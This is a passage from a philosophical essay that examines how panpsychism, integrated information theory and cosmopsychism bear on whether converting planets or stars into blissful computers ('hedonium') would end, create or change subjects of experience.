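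IIT also includes an exclusion rule. A system is conscious only if it has more phi than any of its parts and more than any larger system it belongs to. Conscious systems therefore never overlap. Roelofs and Kuske give the example of a water molecule, which is conscious while it floats in the air but loses its own consciousness when a brain absorbs it. It stops being a subject because it is now part of something more integrated, even though its atoms and bonds haven't changed.

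The rule also implies that minds can merge or split suddenly. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain. Tononi and Koch predict that if surgeons could gradually weaken this connection, one mind would at some point abruptly become two, because each half would have more phi than the whole. If the surgeons strengthened it again, a tiny change would end both minds and begin a single one.

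### Joining IIT to panpsychism

Strict IIT is not panpsychism in the usual sense, because the particles in your brain have no experience of their own while you are conscious. Tononi and Koch also deny that a heap of sand or a group of people is conscious. Mørch uses a looser definition, which requires only that each thing be conscious, consist of conscious parts, or be part of something conscious. Even on this definition, IIT only suggests panpsychism. Its mathematics applies to systems of separate elements, but physicists now think of an electron as a ripple in a continuous field. Someone would have to extend the theory before using it to determine whether a lone electron is conscious.

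Mørch thinks IIT could still help panpsychists a great deal if they use it only to decide when small experiences combine. Fusion theorists lacked a physical sign of fusion, and maximal phi could be that sign without any change to physics. She even calls IIT "a kind of fusion view".

But she finds that the two theories conflict as they stand. Phi depends on the scale at which you describe a system, and IIT uses the scale at which phi is highest. In a brain, this might be the scale of neurons. Finer details would then make no difference to what the brain experiences, so a brain with silicon neurons that worked exactly like ours would have exactly our experiences. Yet silicon and carbon atoms behave differently, and Russellian panpsychists think that such differences come from differences in experience. Here the difference cannot lie in the experience of the whole brain, which is the same in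 both cases, or in the experiences of the atoms, because the exclusion rule says they have none.

Mørch offers two repairs, which have opposite consequences for conversion. One applies the exclusion rule separately at each scale. Particles would then keep their experiences inside a conscious brain, and those experiences would make up the larger mind, as constitutive panpsychists believe. Building hedonium would therefore not end any micro-subjects.

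The other repair keeps the exclusion rule but lets fine physical detail affect the quality of the whole mind's experience. A silicon brain might then see colours we cannot imagine, and its pleasures and pains would feel different from ours but be just as good or bad. The particles would lose their own experiences. Mørch leans slightly towards this version, although she admits nobody knows how the structure of trillions of atoms could show up in the quality of a colour.

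### Whether the exclusion rule is ad hoc

Critics suspect that the exclusion rule exists only to remove unwanted minds. Without it, a neuron, a nation and the whole galaxy would all have some phi and therefore some consciousness. The same would be true of your brain minus any one neuron, so your head would contain a vast number of overlapping minds.

Tononi and Koch defend the rule by appealing to introspection. When you see a room in colour, they say, you do not also have a second experience of the same room without the colour. They also argue that if a neuron makes a difference as part of one conscious system, crediting that difference to an overlapping system as well would count it twice.

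Neither defence is strong, and Goff calls the justification for the rule "decidedly weak". If part of your brain had a separate experience of a colourless room, you would not notice, because the experience would not be yours. Two overlapping things can also share an effect without anyone counting it twice. A rock and its grains both press on the ground, but the ground doesn't bear double the weight.

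A better reply, from Mørch, is that the rule helps explain when people lose consciousness. Phi does not fall to zero in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia, so it is unclear why experience seems to vanish. Under the exclusion rule, it would vanish when the phi of the whole falls below that of its parts, which would then become conscious separately. This explanation would be elegant, but nobody can yet measure phi accurately enough to check it.

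Even if IIT's explanation of sleep is correct, it does not show that particles lose their experiences when they become part of a mind. Mørch's version with a separate rule for each scale explains sleep the same way but lets particles keep their experiences. Goff adds a conscious universe to IIT, which breaks the exclusion rule, and observes that no experiment could distinguish the result from the original theory. So the evidence from human brains may support IIT's account of which large systems are conscious without showing whether building such a system destroys the smaller subjects it is made from.

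The rule also makes a thing's experience depend on its surroundings, which is odd. Seager discusses a similar point by the philosopher Theodore Sider about rocks. If a small piece broke off a rock, the rest would count as a rock, but while the piece is attached we say there is only one rock. This dependence is harmless because it largely reflects how we count rocks. But whether a water molecule feels anything seems to be a fact about the molecule, and it is hard to see how its neighbours could determine it.

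### IIT and digital computers

If IIT is true, hedonium cannot run on ordinary computers. Tononi and Koch conclude that a digital computer would experience next to nothing even if it faithfully simulated a human brain. In a later version of the article, also called *Consciousness*, they describe such a machine as a mere aggregate of transistors and similar components, each with minimal phi. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) adds that this holds whatever software the computer runs. Even if a program simulates neurons that all affect one another, phi depends on how the computer's physical parts affect one another, and most of those parts interact with only a few others.

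Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, worked through the argument for a small case by applying the principles of IIT to a system of simple on-off units and a basic computer that simulated it perfectly. Under IIT, the two were equivalent in function but not in experience, whatever the simulated system did. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could reproduce all our behaviour, possibly by simulating our neurons, without having our experiences.

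*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes three devices that each open a tollbooth gate after eight coins. They behave identically from the outside and even go through matching sequences of states, but their parts affect one another in different ways, so according to IIT they differ in what experience they could have.

This view does not rule out conscious silicon, since *What we are is more than what we do* allows that an artificial brain would be conscious as we are if its physical parts influenced one another much as neurons do. The builders would have to choose their hardware as carefully as their software. If they filled a planet with ordinary processors running simulations of bliss, they would create no blissful mind, but they would also fuse very little of the planet's matter into larger subjects.

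### The evidence for IIT

The best evidence for IIT comes from sleeping, anaesthetized and brain-damaged people. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record the electrical response. The response spreads widely and varies from place to place in conscious people, but stays local or becomes uniform in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia. Tononi and Koch report that a score based on this test was high in every conscious person examined up to 2015. But the score is only a rough stand-in for phi, and people who reject IIT can also expect conscious brains to respond in more complex ways.

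A harder test came in 2025, when the Cogitate Consortium published results from 256 people who looked at pictures while researchers recorded their brain activity. Supporters of IIT and supporters of global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, had agreed on predictions in advance. IIT's supporters expected areas at the back of the brain to stay active and synchronized for as long as a person saw a picture. The researchers found the lasting activity but not the lasting synchronization. Global workspace theory did no better overall. For example, its supporters expected a burst of activity when the picture disappeared, which was mostly missing.

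These results weaken IIT but do not refute it, and they concern neither the exclusion rule nor computers. Some critics doubt that experiments could ever settle those questions. *Is IIT empirically testable, and what does it say about the metaphysics* (Mørch, 2023) discusses Jonathan Birch's worry that IIT departs so far from the materialist assumptions of its rivals that it may be impossible to test against them. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) argues that neither theories based on causal structure nor theories based on function are both falsifiable and non-trivial. Experimenters learn what people experience from what they say and do, but IIT allows two systems, such as the coin counters, to behave identically while differing in experience. If a simulated person insisted that she was happy, IIT's supporters would say that she felt next to nothing, and asking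 her more questions could not show whether they were right.

### An example with 1,000 particles

Suppose a tiny planet consists of 1,000 particles, each a separate subject. If builders turn the whole planet into one unified mind, the fusion view implies that 1,000 subjects end and one begins. A constitutive panpsychist who agreed that the new mind exists would count 1,001 subjects, because the particles would still be subjects inside it.

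If the builders make ordinary chips instead, the number of subjects depends on how much the particles in a chip affect one another. The particles may not fuse, in which case all 1,000 subjects survive. Or the particles in each component may fuse into one very simple subject. With ten particles to a component, the chips would then contain 100 subjects, none of them original.

| After conversion | Original subjects that end | New subjects | Total |
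|---|---|---|---|
| One unified mind | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary chips, no fusion | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary chips, fusion within each component | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

If *k* of the 1,000 particles fuse into *m* minds, *k* subjects end, *m* begin, and 1,000 − *k* + *m* remain. For example, if 600 particles fuse into a single mind and the other 400 stay in its casing, 600 subjects end and 401 remain. The more matter a new mind unifies, the more existing subjects end. The builders cannot avoid this through better engineering, because on the fusion view the same process that makes a large mind ends the small ones.

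If the atoms or molecules of a real planet are already local maxima of phi, their particles fused into larger subjects long ago, and the subjects at risk are the atoms or molecules. There would still be an enormous number of them. But subjects would already be disappearing this way very often, since some molecules from every drink of water would cease to be subjects when they became part of the drinker's brain.

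The disappearance of the small subjects might also be reversible. On Mørch's explanation of dreamless sleep, the larger mind breaks up and small parts of the brain become separately conscious, then lose that separate consciousness on waking. If the builders switched off the happy machine, its particles or components might likewise become subjects again. The fusion view does not settle whether they would be the same subjects as before or new ones in the same matter.

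## The view that the universe itself is the basic subject

In Goff's hybrid view, a conscious universe supplies new minds with their experiences. Cosmopsychists think this universe is the basic subject and every other mind derives from it. If they are right, the builders of hedonium can't create or destroy a basic subject, because there is only one and it exists before and after any conversion. But the builders can change what the universe experiences, and perhaps how well off it is.

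Nagasawa and Wager (2015), in *Panpsychism and Priority Cosmopsychism*, model the view on the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer's idea that the universe is the one basic physical object and everything else depends on it. This reverses the usual view that wholes depend on their parts. Schaffer thinks the universe is more like a circle, whose halves seem to depend on the whole, than a heap of sand, which depends on its grains. Nagasawa and Wager apply this to consciousness, so that your mind is real but exists because the universe's consciousness does.

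Particles are ripples in fields that extend through the whole universe. In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, Goff takes the universe's experience to be what these fields are in themselves, and therefore as complicated as the complete physical description of the world. In *Beyond Combination*, Shani and Joachim Keppler instead identify cosmic consciousness with the vacuum state of the fields, the background activity that remains even in empty space. This version is riskier because it relies on a nonstandard approach to quantum theory.

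### The case for a conscious universe

Panpsychists attribute experience to electrons because physicists describe only how electrons behave. The same argument applies to fields, and it is stronger for fields if they are more basic than particles. But physics does not require treating the whole universe as basic, because a field can also be thought of as a collection of values, one at each point in space.

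Nagasawa and Wager add that matter may divide into ever smaller parts without end. The physicist David Bohm thought his version of quantum physics was consistent with infinitely many levels, and Hans Dehmelt proposed an endless series of structures inside the electron. In such a world, micropsychists would have no basic particles to treat as the basic subjects, and it would be arbitrary to pick one level and attribute experience to the things there. The universe as a whole would still exist. However, nobody has found any structure inside an electron, so this argument shows only that discovering endless levels would refute micropsychism but not cosmopsychism.

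The view's main attraction is that it avoids the combination problem. Nagasawa and Wager imagine a perfectly smooth painting. It could be a section of a larger, equally smooth painting, but it could not consist of small dots. Similarly, your visual experience might be a section of a larger experience rather than a mass of tiny ones. The universe's experience also supplies the structure that Goff found missing from minds made only of particles' experiences.

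Many people find a conscious universe even harder to believe in than conscious electrons. Nagasawa and Wager reply that the universe is more like a brain than an electron is, because it has far more structure. They admit that we have no sign that the universe is conscious and no test for it, but the same is true of electrons. This is a fair reply to other panpsychists, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept either view. The universe's resemblance to a brain is also slight. Marshall (2025), in *What is it like to be the universe?*, mentions a comparison between the web of galaxies and networks of neurons, but notes that it concerns only how matter is distributed, not how the two systems work.

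### How one mind could yield many

Cosmopsychists face their own difficulty, the decombination problem. It is unclear how billions of human minds, each with experiences the others lack, could all derive from one. Shani and Keppler divide the problem in two. The first task is to explain why a conscious universe should yield any smaller subjects. Goff grants that we can easily conceive of a conscious universe that has every experience needed to underlie physics but contains no people or animals with minds of their own. The second task is to show that a subject can contain other subjects without contradiction, and James doubted that this was possible.

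Nagasawa and Wager answer that ordinary experience already divides into segments. You can distinguish the left half of your visual field from the right half, or the reds from the greens, although the whole is more basic than they are. They also borrow Schaffer's explanations of how a single basic thing can vary from place to place. For example, being polka-dotted is a property of a whole cloth, and the universe might similarly be red in one region and blue in another. Individual minds would then be regions of a varied cosmic experience.

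Miller (2021), in *The Decombination Problem for Cosmopsychism is not the Heterogeneity Problem*, objects that this explains variety but not separateness. Someone who eats a smoked salmon bagel while listening to the radio has two very different experiences together. But if Zoë feels awe at the stars while David feels hungry at a barbecue, nobody seems to feel both together. Miller thinks this kind of boundary between experiences makes Zoë and David two subjects, so a universe whose experience contained such boundaries would not be one subject.

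Miller is right that the visual field is a poor model, because its left half is not a separate subject that sees only what is on the left. A cosmopsychist could still reply that the universe feels the awe and the hunger together, while Zoë and David each feel only one of them. The boundary would then limit what Zoë and David experience, but not what the universe experiences. This reply avoids the contradiction, but it does not explain why Zoë and David exist as subjects in addition to the universe.

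The view also seems to imply that the universe has everybody's thoughts. Miri Albahari, who develops a rival view in *Beyond Cosmopsychism and the Great I Am*, worries that the universe would then have contradictory thoughts, since people disagree. But perhaps the universe could experience a thought without believing it. On Goff's hybrid view, the universe never has human thoughts, because the experiences that make them up belong to people instead. This view answers the decombination problem consistently, but it does not explain why these particular minds exist until somebody states the laws it relies on.

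### Whether the universe would feel the change

If the universe's experience underlies every physical fact, any physical change also changes that experience, whether it is kicking a stone or melting a planet's crust. The universe would not necessarily notice, and it may be unable to attend to anything. Your own visual experience may change slightly when a leaf falls from a distant tree, even if you do not attend to the change.

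The effect on the universe's welfare is harder to judge. A splinter injures a tiny part of your body but can spoil your afternoon, because nerves carry signals from your finger to a brain that controls your attention and mood. Nobody has found anything that does this for the universe as a whole. If the universe's experience is only the sum of what happens in each place, converting one planet would change it very little.

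Cosmopsychists also disagree about what the universe feels. Goff once thought its experience was probably a mess, while the philosopher Timothy Sprigge thought the universe was content and even joyful. According to Marshall, Sprigge's universe is a single eternal experience that includes every moment of history. It can't become happier when the builders switch on their machine, because the machine's pleasure is already part of it. The builders' choice would still help determine what that eternal experience contains.

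Marshall finds some support for Sprigge in reports of mystical experience, such as Jean Houston's account of feeling at age six that she was everything and that the universe was full of fellow feeling. Marshall admits that researchers can choose accounts that fit their theories and people may struggle to describe such experiences accurately. Roelofs and Kuske note that a feeling of blissful unity can also be a symptom of epilepsy. Finding the brain process that causes an experience does not show that the experience is an illusion, as they point out, but joy felt in a human brain is poor evidence about what the rest of the universe feels.

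Coleman (2025), in *Panpsychism's problem of evil?*, discusses Mørch's picture of a "Swiss-cheese" universe, whose mind includes the experiences of some things within it but not others. Your body is part of the universe, but the universe's mind might not include your experiences. Mørch argues that no two subjects can share a single experience. If she is right, the universe and a happy machine cannot both have the very same pleasure.

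That leaves three possibilities for a hedonium machine:

- **Sharing:** the universe and the machine have the same pleasure, as they could if Mørch is wrong. The machine's happiness is then part of the universe's happiness.
- **Copying:** the universe has a separate experience just like the machine's. Coleman suggests that something similar could happen between a person and a conscious part of the person's brain.
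- **A gap:** only the machine feels the pleasure, and the universe gains nothing from it.

Goff's hybrid view is closest to the third, because a hedonium machine would take over experiences that had belonged to the universe. The universe might therefore lose something each time the builders made a happy mind, but it might be no worse off if what it lost was unpleasant or neutral.

If the builders converted enough matter, the universe might seem to have no experience left. Goff considers a similar worry about integrated information theory. If that theory determines where new subjects appear, even protons may be subjects, and subjects of various sizes may take up all the matter there is. He replies that the fields also fill the space between protons, so the universe would keep the experience there. His reply also suggests that a planet's matter may have passed out of the universe's experience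 long before any builders arrived.

### Cosmic minds with different consequences

Freya Mathews holds that the universe and living organisms are selves, but other things are not. An organism maintains itself and has ends of its own. Roelofs and Kuske report her contrasting example of a heat-seeking missile, which detonates when it touches the right kind of heat source. Finding one does not matter to the missile. If Mathews is right, a lifeless planet is not a self, so dismantling it would not end one. But an ordinary computer is not a self either, and nothing would matter to it, however well it simulated happiness. To create a self, the builders would have to make something closer to an organism.

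Mathews also thinks the universe communicates with us. In the right setting, a bird that appears at a funeral might be the universe's response to people who have called on it. Roelofs and Kuske object that the universe would need thoughts and intentions, as well as experience, to send a definite message. A cynic would also call these events coincidences. Mathews's view gives the builders at most a reason to ask the universe before converting a planet, and no way to recognize a refusal.

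Closer To Truth, a website about science and philosophy, quotes Goff's more recent conclusion that the universe is a conscious mind with purposes that are "still unfolding". His evidence is that the laws of physics seem unusually well suited to life, and he suggests that the universe chose them for that reason. If the universe has goals, a motivational sentientist could give it moral status even if it feels neither pleasure nor pain, because converting matter into computation could frustrate those goals. For example, if the universe wanted rational beings to exist, machines that feel bliss but cannot think might do little to serve that goal. But Goff leaves many details of the universe's plan open, and we can infer almost nothing from laws that permit life about what the universe would want done with a barren planet.

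Bernardo Kastrup, an idealist, thinks that everything that exists is mental. On his view, living things are parts of one universal mind that have become cut off from the rest, like the separate personalities of someone with dissociative identity disorder. Lifeless matter is how the universal mind's activity looks from outside, much as brain activity is how a person's thoughts look to a surgeon. Converting a planet into a computer would therefore change what the universal mind experiences, but Kastrup denies that a computer would become a subject of its own. Marshall describes the universal mind as instinctive and lacking self-consciousness, so it presumably has no deliberate plan that the conversion could disrupt.

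Dissociative identity disorder gives cosmopsychists a possible example of one mind that contains several. But it is disputed whether the personalities are separate subjects who are conscious at the same time. The disorder also occurs in a brain, whose physical parts could keep the personalities separate. Kastrup cannot explain how minds are separated that way, because he thinks physical parts are only appearances of mental ones.

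Jiri Benovsky solves the decombination problem by holding that the world is the only object, and so the only subject. Roelofs and Kuske explain that this subject may seem tree-like to itself in one place and human-like in another, but it is mistaken if it takes the tree or the human for an independent thing. Converting a planet into computation would therefore make the one subject feel happy in that place. Benovsky still has to explain why there seem to be many minds. Roelofs and Kuske point out that one person can sleep while another brushes their teeth, and that neither has the other's memories.

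| View | Could dismantling a lifeless planet end a subject? | Could a computer be a new subject? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathews | No | Only if it were a self-maintaining system like an organism |
| Goff | Only if the planet had met the conditions for a new subject | Yes, if it met those conditions |
| Kastrup | No | No |
| Benovsky | No | No, but the one subject could feel happy there |

### Whether harm to anything is harm to oneself

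Some people conclude from views like these that "we are all one", and that anyone who harms another thing harms themselves. Mørch (2024), in *Does Panpsychism Mean that "We Are All One"?*, asks whether panpsychism would make egoism irrational as well as immoral. Roelofs and Kuske set out the four meanings of the slogan that she distinguishes:

1. We are all parts of the same whole.
2. We all have the same basic nature, because we are all forms of consciousness.
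3. We have different everyday selves but share one deeper, "transcendental" self.
4. We are all literally the same person.

Mørch thinks many panpsychists should accept the first two claims, but neither makes egoism irrational. One department can gain at another's expense even though both belong to the same company. Two people have the same basic nature, but when one breaks a leg, the other's leg does not hurt. She is unsure that the third claim makes sense. Only the fourth clearly implies that harm to any conscious being is harm to oneself, and she thinks panpsychism supports it only moderately.

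Nautilus' *Is Everyone the Same Person?* explains how the fourth claim could be true even though we are unaware of each other's experiences. You have forgotten dreams you had last year, but they were still your dreams. Other people's experiences might be yours in the same way, but separated from you by place instead of time. The essay also presents the philosopher Arnold Zuboff's argument that your experiences are yours because they are directly present to you, and that everyone else's experiences are present in exactly the same way, so they must be yours too.

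This argument is too quick. Two lamps can shine in exactly the same way and still be two lamps. A defender can reply that lamps differ in location, whereas a bare point of view has no features of its own, but there might still be two points of view that are exactly alike. The better argument for a shared self starts from the difficulty of saying what makes someone the same individual over time. You might expect to feel the pain of an operation even if a pill had first wiped your memory and changed your personality. If who you are doesn't depend on memory, personality or a particular set of atoms, perhaps nothing separates you from everyone else. But there may instead be no lasting selves, or we may not have found what makes a self last.

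If everyone is the same person, a selfish builder should care about any suffering in the planet's matter, because the builder would be the one suffering. But the builder would also feel all the pleasure of the finished machine, so the claim does not by itself count against conversion. It also removes the objection that conversion would sacrifice some subjects for the benefit of others.

### Whether stars and planets have minds of their own

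The universe can be conscious without its planets being conscious, just as a person can be conscious without their bones being conscious. Some panpsychists believe that stars and planets are subjects. Universalists believe that every object is a subject, while others argue that stars or planets are special.

Fechner thought the Earth had a mind that included the minds of its inhabitants. He argued that the Earth resembles an organism because it is a unified body that develops from within. When critics said that minds require nerves, he replied that violins need strings to make music but flutes do not. This comparison is difficult to apply because we can hear a flute but have no similar way to find out whether the Earth feels anything. Fechner's case is also weaker for a barren planet, which has no inhabitants whose minds could contribute to its own.

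In *Is the Sun Conscious?* (2021), the biologist Rupert Sheldrake starts from theories that identify consciousness with electromagnetic fields in the brain. The sun has enormous, constantly changing magnetic fields, so he suggests that it might have a mind too, and might even use solar flares to regulate itself and the solar system. Physicists explain flares by the movement of the sun's hot, electrically conducting gas, which twists the magnetic field until it suddenly rearranges itself and releases energy. Sheldrake could reply that this process is what a solar thought looks like from outside, just as firing neurons are what a human thought looks like. That reply is consistent with the physics, but it means that flares are not evidence that the sun is thinking.

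The physicist Gregory Matloff has looked for evidence of consciousness in the motions of stars. Astronomers have long known of Parenago's discontinuity, a fairly sharp difference between the motions of hotter and cooler stars. Matloff interprets the data as showing that cooler stars, including stars like the sun, circle the galaxy slightly faster than hotter ones. Molecules can form in the outer layers of cooler stars, and he suggests that these molecules might make a star conscious and able to adjust its course, perhaps by ejecting jets of material in one direction.

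The usual explanation is that the stars differ in age. Hot, massive stars burn out quickly, so those we see are young and still move much like the gas they formed from. Cooler stars live much longer, and the gravity of gas clouds and the galaxy's spiral arms has deflected many of them over billions of years, making their motions more varied. Matloff hoped that measurements from the Gaia spacecraft would show whether the pattern extends far beyond the sun's neighbourhood. But stars age everywhere, so a widespread pattern would not favour conscious stars over the usual explanation. Better evidence would be a star that changed course when no known force could have moved it. If the star used a jet to steer, the jet would leave visible traces.

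If a star is a subject, dismantling it would end a mind that might be billions of years old, even though the star's particles and the universe survived. On Goff's view, that mind's experiences would return to the universe. On Sheldrake's hypothesis, the mind would presumably end when the builders stopped the flows of gas that maintain the star's magnetic field, perhaps long before they removed all its matter. They could avoid this by leaving the star intact and collecting its light to power machines elsewhere. Sheldrake's argument also gives them less reason to worry about a planet like Mars, which no longer has a global magnetic field.

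## Whether conversion can change the amount of experience

Taking apart a conscious star would end a mind, but the star's matter might have as much experience afterwards as before. The total amount of experience could depend on the number of particles, their energy, how fast they interact, or how they are organized. The same conversion can increase the total by one of these measures and decrease it by another.

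### The number of particles

On the simplest view, each basic particle has a fixed amount of experience, so the total changes only if particles begin or cease to exist. Lewtas holds a similar view, that all particles of one type have the same experiences, just as all electrons have the same charge.

Suppose builders turn a rocky planet into computers. Splitting silica into silicon and oxygen changes the chemical bonds between atoms, but it leaves the nuclei unchanged and destroys almost no particles. If the amount of experience depends only on the number of particles, the computers and the leftover material together have about as much experience as the planet had.

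Turning a star into chips is different because it would require nuclear fusion, which joins light nuclei into heavier ones and is unrelated to the fusion of minds. The sun has more than 99% of the solar system's mass, but nearly all of it is hydrogen and helium, which are useless for making chips. Suppose builders fuse 28 hydrogen atoms into one atom of silicon-28. Each hydrogen atom has one proton and one electron, but a silicon-28 nucleus has 14 protons and 14 neutrons, so 14 protons must become neutrons. A proton usually does this by giving off a neutrino and a positron, which is the electron's antiparticle. Each positron soon meets an electron and both vanish, leaving only radiation, so 14 of the 28 electrons are gone by the end.

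Whether that reduces the amount of experience depends on which particles have any. In *The Silence of Physics*, Dainton (2021) points out that Nagel's argument for panpsychism works best if everything consists of one kind of atom. If those atoms have experience in brains, they presumably have it everywhere. But physicists now recognize many kinds of basic particle, including quarks, electrons, neutrinos and photons. Perhaps only some kinds are conscious, such as those with an electric charge. The table counts the neutrinos that escape, and three quarks for each proton or neutron.

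| Particles with experience | In 28 hydrogen atoms | After fusion into silicon-28 |
|---|---|---|
| Electrons only | 28 | 14 |
| Quarks only | 84 | 84 |
| Quarks and electrons | 112 | 98 |
| Quarks, electrons and neutrinos | 112 | 112 |

Fusion also releases photons, so if photons have experience too, the builders might increase the number of subjects.

Counting particles may also be a mistake. A proton contains a changing number of short-lived particles as well as its three main quarks, and fields may be more basic than particles. In *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics?*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik notes that adding up the experiences of fields is much less natural than adding up those of separate things. If the fields are the subjects of experience, conversion changes their state but not their number.

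Even if electrons are what matters, the builders may not be responsible for all the losses, because stars also destroy electrons when they fuse hydrogen. The sun destroys roughly 2 × 10³⁸ every second. The builders' effect should therefore be measured against what would have happened without them. In the silicon example, all the electron losses occur by the time the hydrogen has become helium, because seven helium nuclei already contain the 14 protons and 14 neutrons needed for a silicon nucleus. Builders who used only helium that a star had already made would destroy no more electrons. But a star like the sun dies with much of its hydrogen unused, and builders who fused that hydrogen would destroy electrons that would otherwise have survived. Taking the star apart early and storing its hydrogen would preserve electrons that the star would have destroyed.

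### Energy

Tomasik suggests that sentience in basic physics might relate directly to energy. If so, nobody could change how much sentience there is, because energy is conserved. The panpsychist Strawson also connects experience with energy, proposing that "all energy is an experience-involving phenomenon" (quoted in Closer to Truth's *Strawson's Realistic Monism and Real Materialism*).

On this measure, rebuilding the planet makes almost no difference. Splitting silica into silicon and oxygen takes energy equivalent to about two ten-billionths of the silica's mass, and the builders would have to get that energy from elsewhere, such as sunlight. Making silicon from hydrogen has a larger effect, because a silicon atom has about 0.86% less mass than the 28 hydrogen atoms used to make it, and the difference leaves as radiation, including neutrinos. The total energy stays the same, but some of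 it is no longer in the machine. About five sixths of the energy released comes from turning hydrogen into helium, which a star might have done anyway.

If experience follows energy, it must go wherever the radiation goes, and it is hard to see how light could have experience. Dainton argues that special relativity makes it hard to say what it would be like to be a ray of light. No time passes along a light ray's own path, so it is unclear how any experience it had could last. Dainton suggests that panpsychists could deny that light exists, but calls this radical.

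Strawson also argues that because mass and energy can be converted into each other, everything physical probably has the same inner nature. Dainton thinks this relies on a dubious view of energy. One reason for doubt is that a thing's energy depends on how the observer is moving. A suitcase on a moving train has no kinetic energy relative to the passengers but a good deal relative to someone on the platform. It would be strange if the amount of experience in the suitcase also depended on the observer's motion.

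A panpsychist could avoid this by counting only rest energy, the energy a thing has when it is at rest. But a photon is never at rest and has no rest energy, so mass that became light would lose its experience, at least until something absorbed the light. Conservation of energy would then no longer guarantee a fixed total of experience. That guarantee is also uncertain on the largest scales, because light loses energy as the universe expands and physicists have no agreed way to define the energy of the whole universe.

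### The speed of interaction

Some of Tomasik's other suggestions, however, imply that conversion could change the amount of experience. If the amount depends on how much happens, builders can change it by heating or cooling matter. Tomasik points out that atomic events are far faster than anything people notice, so they might count for more per second. Tomasik also thinks the plasma in stars is more "lifelike" than the molecules in a solid because it changes rapidly.

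The centre of the sun is at about 15 million kelvin, or 50,000 times room temperature. The average speed of particles in a gas rises with the square root of temperature, so a nucleus there moves roughly 200 times faster than it would in a rock at room temperature. If the amount of experience increases with this motion, turning a star into cold computers would remove most of the experience in its matter, even if every particle survived. Turning a planet into computers would remove much less, because most of the planet is already solid and far cooler than a star.

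But it is unclear what counts as an interaction. Electrons in a cold rock are always attracted to nuclei and repelled by each other, and atoms vibrate slightly even at absolute zero. The solid may have nearly as much experience as the plasma if every such influence counts, but it has far less if only collisions count. Panpsychists have no obvious reason to prefer either rule.

Builders of hedonium would probably want their machines cold. According to Landauer's principle, a computer that erases a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which is proportional to temperature. Tomasik cites Anders Sandberg's observation that this minimum is about a hundred times lower at 3 kelvin, the background temperature of space, than at room temperature. The builders could erase about a hundred times as many bits with the same energy. Cooling the machine would let them create more experience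 if experience follows computation, but would reduce it if experience follows the motion of atoms. Tomasik also asks whether a computer's waste heat might have moral status, and whether a less efficient computer would matter more per operation.

Robert Freitas's "sentience quotient" rates matter by how many bits per second it processes per kilogram, and each step on the scale is a tenfold increase. Tomasik reports that the scale runs from −70 to 50, with human brains at around 13. On this measure, conversion could increase the total enormously. But the quotient measures information processing rather than consciousness, so a panpsychist would still need to argue that consciousness increases with processing.

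### Organization

If the amount of experience depends instead on organization, the builders in the planet example could change it without adding or removing any matter. They could turn a negligible amount of experience into an enormous amount by rearranging the planet, or destroy experience by taking apart something that was already well organized. IIT is an example of such a view, though by its measure a planet full of ordinary chips would still have very little consciousness.

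Lewtas denies that organization can change the total amount of consciousness. He thinks nobody can create or destroy consciousness, and that organization can only gather it into larger minds. He compares this with small drops of water joining to make a bigger drop, which leaves fewer drops but the same amount of water. On his view, as on Mørch's explanation, a larger mind breaks up in dreamless sleep, and he thinks the same happens at death.

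His main argument is that any increase would mean experience had come from nothing, and panpsychists adopted their view to avoid that. He also argues that basic experience should resemble basic physical properties such as charge, which physicists find to be conserved.

Neither argument is decisive. Physicists also study quantities that are not conserved, such as the number of photons, and nobody knows which kind experience would resemble. The main argument also does not account for how arrangement can affect an amount without anything coming from nothing. Each atom in a piece of iron is a tiny magnet. The atoms' magnetic fields nearly cancel when they point in random directions, but add up to a strong field when they line up. The amount of experience in a planet might depend on arrangement in a similar way. Lewtas could reply that experiences do not cancel each other out as magnetic fields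 do, but he would need a reason.

Lewtas thinks each basic kind of experience is conserved separately, so redness can never become the taste of salt. If he is right and pleasure is a basic kind, the universe contains a fixed amount of it. The builders of hedonium could gather existing pleasure into a machine but could not add any. If pleasure is instead a blend of other experiences, they could make more by mixing the ingredients. The total amount of experience would stay the same, but more of it would be pleasant.

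### How long a particle's experience lasts

Lewtas also thinks that basic particles have their experiences all the time. According to Conscious Entities' *Quark consciousness* (2013), a blog post about his earlier work, one reason is that a quark has no parts that could be rearranged. A quark that experiences red therefore goes on experiencing red and does not respond to anything around it. If he is right, heating a free particle or moving it into a computer chip does not change what it feels, and experience does not depend on how fast particles interact.

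The argument from having no parts is weak. As far as physicists know, an electron has no parts, but the direction of its spin can change. Gottlieb and Fischer report a better argument from Lewtas, that basic things have all their non-relational properties continuously. An electron's mass, for example, never changes. If experience is like mass in this respect, it lasts as long as the electron does.

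An electron has no lighter charged particle to turn into, so it could decay only by violating the conservation of electric charge. *A test of electric charge conservation with Borexino* (Agostini, Appel and colleagues, 2015) reports a search for electrons decaying into a neutrino and a photon, using an exceptionally pure liquid that gives off light when particles deposit energy in it. The search showed with 90% confidence that an electron's average lifetime is at least 6.6 × 10²⁸ years, or nearly five billion billion times the age of the universe, and electrons may never decay.

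The bound also depends on what an electron would decay into. A decay into three neutrinos would be harder to detect because the neutrinos would almost always escape. *Search for charge nonconservation and Pauli exclusion principle violation* (2022) describes a search for the small amount of energy that a germanium atom would release after losing an electron this way. The search set a lower bound of 3.2 × 10²⁵ years on the electron's lifetime. On either figure, almost none of a planet's electrons would decay during any conversion.

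Gottlieb and Fischer conclude that if electrons have any welfare, and have it continuously for the lifetime of the universe, each one might have a greater capacity for welfare than any human. This conclusion depends on tiny amounts of welfare adding up over time. Measurements of the electron's lifetime also concern only spontaneous decay, so they do not show that an electron would survive an encounter with a positron.

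### Whether annihilation is a death

Everything people do moves electrons, but moving an electron need not make it better or worse off. Gottlieb and Fischer look for something that might, and choose pair annihilation, in which an electron and a positron collide and annihilate, producing two photons. They have in mind particle accelerators and, more speculatively, antimatter engines. Making silicon from hydrogen would also cause about 14 pair annihilations for each silicon atom.

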